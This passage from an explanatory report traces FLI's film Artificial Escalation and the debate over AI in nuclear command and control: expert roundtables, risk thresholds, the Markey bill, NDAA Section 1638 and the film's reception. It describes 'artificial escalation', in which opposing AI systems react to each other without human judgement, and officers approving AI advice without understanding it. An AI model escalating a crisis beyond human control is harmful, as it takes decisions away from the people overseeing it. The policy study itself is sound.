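Messmer argues that AI in early warning might analyse data faster and so give leaders more time to think. The film's militaries adopt AI partly for this reason. Messmer also warns of false alarms and the lack of data from real nuclear crises. According to the Federation of American Scientists, participants in the 2025 roundtable added that quicker analysis might encourage quicker decisions, which would eliminate the extra time. They also noted that governments could gain time in other ways, such as by ending launch on warning.

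Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, agree with FLI that a promise of human oversight can create "a false sense of security", but they do not rule out AI in nuclear command and control. They propose that states agree on a maximum risk of accidental launch, such as one in 10 million per year, and allow any combination of people and machines that stays below it. US regulators already set numerical safety goals of this kind for nuclear power stations.

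To estimate the risk, analysts would list the safeguards that must all fail before an error leads to a launch, and multiply the probabilities of failure. Suppose a warning system produces one false alarm a year. Automatic checks miss one in 1,000 such alarms, officers wrongly accept one in 100 of those that remain, and the president orders a launch after one in 100 of those. The yearly risk is then 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in 10 million. If the officers accept whatever the system shows them, the risk is a hundred times higher. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the risk depends on whether officers defer to the system. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that such methods are limited in dealing with human and organisational factors, so the rate of deference, the most important number, may also be the hardest to estimate. They argue that if states cannot calculate the risk with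 confidence, they will at least have learned that a promise of human control is inadequate.

### Where experts would allow AI

Neither of the two roundtables that FLI funded endorsed a complete ban. Participants in 2025 observed that AI is already part of early warning and signal processing in NC3, and considered it most useful where the stakes are low, real data exist, and people can check the results. The Federation of American Scientists' report on the 2026 meeting, which had more than 60 participants, divides the possible uses into eight groups and finds that the risks vary greatly between them.

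| Use of AI | FLI's primer | The two roundtables |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance and logistics | No specific proposal | Low risk |
| Communications | Possibly stabilising | Could help to verify messages |
| Early warning | Strict regulation | Useful, but false alarms are a danger |
| Advice to commanders | Strict regulation | Among the riskiest uses |
| Authority to launch | A ban on automated retaliation | Off limits |

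The risk of using AI in early warning is the hardest to judge. The 2025 participants considered it fairly low-risk for older, rule-based software to merge the data, but became more concerned when they considered generative AI, which produces text and images. The 2026 participants thought AI could improve intelligence analysis but might make an accidental error more likely when it combines data from warning sites.

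At the 2026 meeting, one panellist argued that slow communication between governments gives them a chance to hold back, and that faster systems could take that chance away. The Federation of American Scientists also warns of "function creep", in which a tool the military introduces for maintenance or analysis gradually begins to influence decisions. Its report recommends a new review before any such change, and tests of officers and AI working together under realistic conditions. These tests could measure how often officers accept bad advice, which the crisis games did not measure.

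## How the film was used, who saw it and how it was received

FLI released *Artificial Escalation* the day before the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI. Aguirre, Javorsky and Tegmark mentioned that meeting at the end of their *Bulletin* article and argued that it was time to "set hard limits". FLI had also released its 2021 *Slaughterbots* sequel shortly before UN talks on autonomous weapons.

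The Council met on 18 July 2023 and adopted no resolution. According to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter, Secretary-General António Guterres called for transparency, accountability and oversight of AI, said nuclear weapons needed to stay under human control, and asked states to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. FLI had similar aims, but the film had been public for only a day, and Guterres had opposed autonomous weapons for years.

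### The bill in Congress

The main proposal in Washington on AI and nuclear launch, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, predated the film. Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck introduced it in April 2023. It would have barred spending federal money to launch a nuclear weapon by an automated system without meaningful human control, according to Markey's press release, which Framingham Source reprinted. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Pentagon had already promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The sponsors wanted a law because a later administration could change that policy. The bill had 25 co-sponsors in the House, 20 Democrats and five Republicans, according to its entry in the American Institute of Physics' list of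 science bills.

The bill would probably not have prevented the war in the film's backstory, where people order every missile launch. It might have applied if "meaningful human control" required leaders to have accurate information, but that would be a very broad reading.

In July, Markey proposed the bill as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets US defence policy. Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* helped him publicise it. On 20 July, Markey met Kai Bird, co-author of the biography that inspired the film, and Bird endorsed the amendment, Fox News reported. Roll Call's *‘Oppenheimer’ sparks nuclear debate. Will Congress join in?* (2023) appeared the next day, four days after FLI released *Artificial Escalation*. The article describes Markey's efforts but does not mention FLI's film, which covers almost exactly the same subject as the bill.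 Congress never passed the bill.

### Use with lawmakers

The Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) newsletters for July to September 2023 and its annual report for that year don't mention any showing of the film to lawmakers. On the film's web page, FLI asks viewers to read about the risks and share the film. It doesn't ask them to support a particular bill or contact their representatives.

FLI did not promote the film for long in its newsletter. The August issue, *'Imagine A World' is out today!*, leads with a new podcast about hopeful futures and does not mention the film. The September issue, *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later*, mentions it once, at the end of an item on the fortieth anniversary of Petrov's false alarm.

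Tegmark did not mention the film or AI in nuclear command in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark* (Tegmark, 2023), his statement to a US Senate forum on AI and innovation on 24 October 2023. He asked for independent audits and licences for powerful AI systems, cybersecurity standards, a federal regulator, legal liability for developers and more money for safety research. His main nuclear example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station, which he used to argue that poor regulation can cripple an industry. The forum's topic partly explains the omission, but he also discussed nuclear power, social media and superintelligence, so nuclear command was evidently not a priority for him that day.

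The clearest documented use of the film in policy work is in a footnote to Chaudhry and Klein's November 2023 recommendations to the US government, where they cite it as a dramatised account of what they call "artificial escalation". They define this as a type of inadvertent escalation in which opposing AI systems respond to each other's moves or information instead of to human judgement, so that each response provokes a stronger one. The film's title became a technical term, at least in FLI's own writing. In the backstory, the definition fits the exchange of alerts at 2:28 a.m. very well, but it fits the final hour poorly because people are making the decisions by then.

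### FLI's recommendations after the film

Chaudhry and Klein mainly recommend that the United States prohibit or very strictly limit AI in the highest-risk areas of military decision-making. Where AI remains in NC3, they want meaningful human control at every step, since a person who is involved only at the end is unlikely to stop an escalation.

They also want a US law requiring meaningful human control over any potentially lethal military decision, nuclear or conventional. The Pentagon's existing directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which they think could mean very little in some operations. The law would cover weapons like the underwater drone that sinks the *Nebraska*, but that drone is Chinese, so China would need a similar rule.

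Chaudhry and Klein also make recommendations that have little to do with AI. They want the United States to promise never to start a nuclear war and to improve its hotlines with rival states. They do not recommend ending launch on warning, although that is probably the change most likely to have prevented the nuclear exchange in the backstory. They also propose stress tests of military AI before the government buys it, research on how to keep military decisions at human speed, and licences for powerful civilian AI. Licensing goes well beyond the film's subject, but they propose it because civilian systems could produce disinformation or help with cyberattacks that then affect a nuclear crisis.

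FLI addressed other governments in its *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), written with the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in India. The framework combines a prohibition on offensive AI capabilities with voluntary national measures, international cooperation and a high-level political declaration. The two organizations propose shared guidelines on safety, ethics and performance, possibly with joint research and simulation exercises. Technical experts from the five permanent members of the Security Council would meet periodically, and senior leaders would meet at least once every two years.

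Regular meetings would address a major weakness in the film, where Washington and Beijing have no reliable way to talk. But the proposal leaves out India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which also have nuclear weapons. The national measures are voluntary, so a state that expects an advantage from AI could ignore them. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), notes that states have discussed human involvement at length but may keep adding AI to their nuclear forces for strategic advantage or because they fear being left behind.

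FLI's largest project in this area was its partnership with the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which included the two roundtables on nuclear risk. The project also covered biological weapons, cybersecurity, the military use of AI and the governance of the most advanced systems. It ended on 20 May 2026, almost three years after the film, with a four-hour afternoon forum on Capitol Hill, announced in FAS's *AI & Global Risk Capitol Hill Forum* (2026). FLI's concerns were one part of the forum's much wider discussion of AI. That evening, after 18 months of work, the partners presented a report on converging risks at a gala in the International Spy Museum, according to FAS (2026).

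### What governments adopted

Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first time the leaders of the film's two rival powers had publicly agreed on the point, but their statement is not a treaty and includes no means of verification.

A month later, Biden signed the NDAA for fiscal year 2025. Section 1638 makes it US policy that AI should not undermine nuclear safeguards, including checks that a command is authentic, according to the summary in *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act*, an entry in ETO AGORA's database of AI laws. The section also preserves the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions".

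Section 1638 is weaker than Markey's bill in two ways. It states a policy but does not cut off money for systems that violate it. Positive human action is also a lower standard than meaningful human control, because someone can turn a key or accept a recommendation without understanding the situation. In the film, the officers take a positive action each time they approve TLDR's advice.

The advocacy group Encode takes some of the credit for the section. In *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, Encode reports that it led a coalition, worked with the armed services committees of both houses and helped develop key parts of the text. It also welcomes the policy's approval of AI in early warning and strategic communications, which FLI's *Bulletin* article had opposed. FLI's *2023 Annual Report* lists Encode, then called Encode Justice, among the organisations FLI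 worked with on communications. FLI may therefore have had some indirect influence, but this connection is not evidence that the film played a part.

Congress has since turned to the military use of AI more generally. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep people in charge of lethal force. His aim is close to Chaudhry and Klein's recommendation on conventional weapons. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) covers the bill's progress through committee. The outcome was still open in October 2026, when the Center for American Progress urged Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to include strong safeguards in the defence act for fiscal year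 2027.

Many arms control specialists now share the film's view that a human in the loop is not enough. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, called the principle necessary but "woefully insufficient" in the association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026). He also thinks politicians, diplomats and legislators are failing to keep pace with the technology. Kimball had just returned from a three-day meeting at the Vatican, where Nobel laureates, nuclear experts, religious leaders and employees of AI companies discussed AI and nuclear war and issued an appeal for immediate action.

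Chaudhry and Klein cite a *Bulletin* article in which Peter Rautenbach made the same argument in February 2023, five months before the film's release. Markey's bill and the Pentagon's policy are also older than the film, so officials and campaigners could have reached all of these positions without seeing it.

### Audience and reviews

FLI has not reported how many people watched the film. Its video page has no view count, and its annual report mentions no audience figure, festival or award. In the report's opening letter, however, Tegmark and Aguirre list the film among their "impactful projects".

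The figures FLI does publish cover its general audience. Its newsletter had more than 40,000 subscribers a month after announcing the film. FLI also counted over 1,300 articles that mentioned the institute in a six-month period, but the open letter on pausing AI probably drew most of that attention, so the count is a poor measure of the film's reception.

FLI's press release *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts* (2021) advertises over 70 million views for the original *Slaughterbots* and awards at Cannes. FLI would have had good reason to publicise similar numbers for *Artificial Escalation*, so their absence suggests a smaller audience, though it doesn't show how much smaller.

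The most prominent coverage was TIME's interview with Tegmark in September 2023, the month the magazine named him one of the 100 most influential people in AI. The first two questions were about the film and military guardrails, and the other six were about AI in general. Asked which science-fiction book or film best represents AI's most likely future, Tegmark chose Adam McKay's *Don't Look Up*, a satire in which politicians ignore an approaching comet, and said the comet could stand for superintelligence. He said his biggest concern was human extinction in the coming decades. He evidently saw AI in nuclear command as one of several dangers, and not the largest.

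The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a respected publication, hosted the film alongside FLI's article. This shows that its editors thought the subject worth their readers' time, but they did not publish an independent assessment of the film with it.

Newspapers and film magazines seem not to have reviewed the film. Other responses are brief and mostly favourable. The Digital Speaker, a futurist's blog, recommended it as a "must-watch short movie". On the discussion forum Scanalyst, one viewer found the scenario "entirely plausible", mainly because people already struggle to tell real data from fake. These responses came from people already interested in the subject and are too few to show what a wider audience thought.

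There also seems to be no published criticism of the film itself, whereas Scharre published a detailed rebuttal of *Slaughterbots* within weeks. This may be because few critics saw *Artificial Escalation*. It may also be harder to rebut, since it makes no claim about a particular weapon that an expert could check against existing defences.

### Comparison with *WarGames* and *The Day After*

FLI's hopes for such films are clear from its 2023 Future of Life Award, which went to Walter Parkes and Larry Lasker for *WarGames*, and to Brandon Stoddard, Edward Hume and Nicholas Meyer for *The Day After*. On 13 November 2023, the day before Chaudhry and Klein's recommendations, FLI released a video about the two films titled *How two films saved the world from nuclear war*.

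President Ronald Reagan saw both films. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David in June 1983 and a few days later asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether someone could really break into the military's most sensitive computers. Vessey looked into it and reported that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. Fifteen months later, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers. This is unusually good evidence that a film affected policy, though the policy concerned computer security rather than nuclear war.

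Reagan saw *The Day After* in October 1983, more than a month before about 100 million Americans watched it on television. He wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed" and that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent and to make sure there was never a nuclear war, so the film did not turn him against nuclear weapons as such. Its effect is difficult to separate from that of other events. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and later that autumn the Pentagon briefed Reagan on its plans for nuclear war. He noted in his memoirs that the events in the briefing resembled those in the film. In 1987, after long negotiations and a change of leadership in Moscow, he signed a treaty eliminating a class of nuclear missiles. *The Day After* may have made him more willing to negotiate, but the claim that it "saved the world" goes far beyond the evidence.

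No official has publicly described watching *Artificial Escalation*, asking a question because of it or changing a policy afterwards. Reaching an audience was also much harder for a short online film, which competes with everything else on the internet, than for the earlier films. *WarGames* was a hit in cinemas, and *The Day After* aired on a national network when most Americans had only a few channels.

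A closer modern equivalent is *A House of Dynamite* (2025), Kathryn Bigelow's feature film about officials responding to a single missile headed for the United States. Arms Control Association's *Film Perspective* cites opinion surveys suggesting that the film might lead more people to demand action on nuclear weapons. Similar surveys could have shown whether *Artificial Escalation* changed its viewers' minds, but FLI's annual report mentions none.
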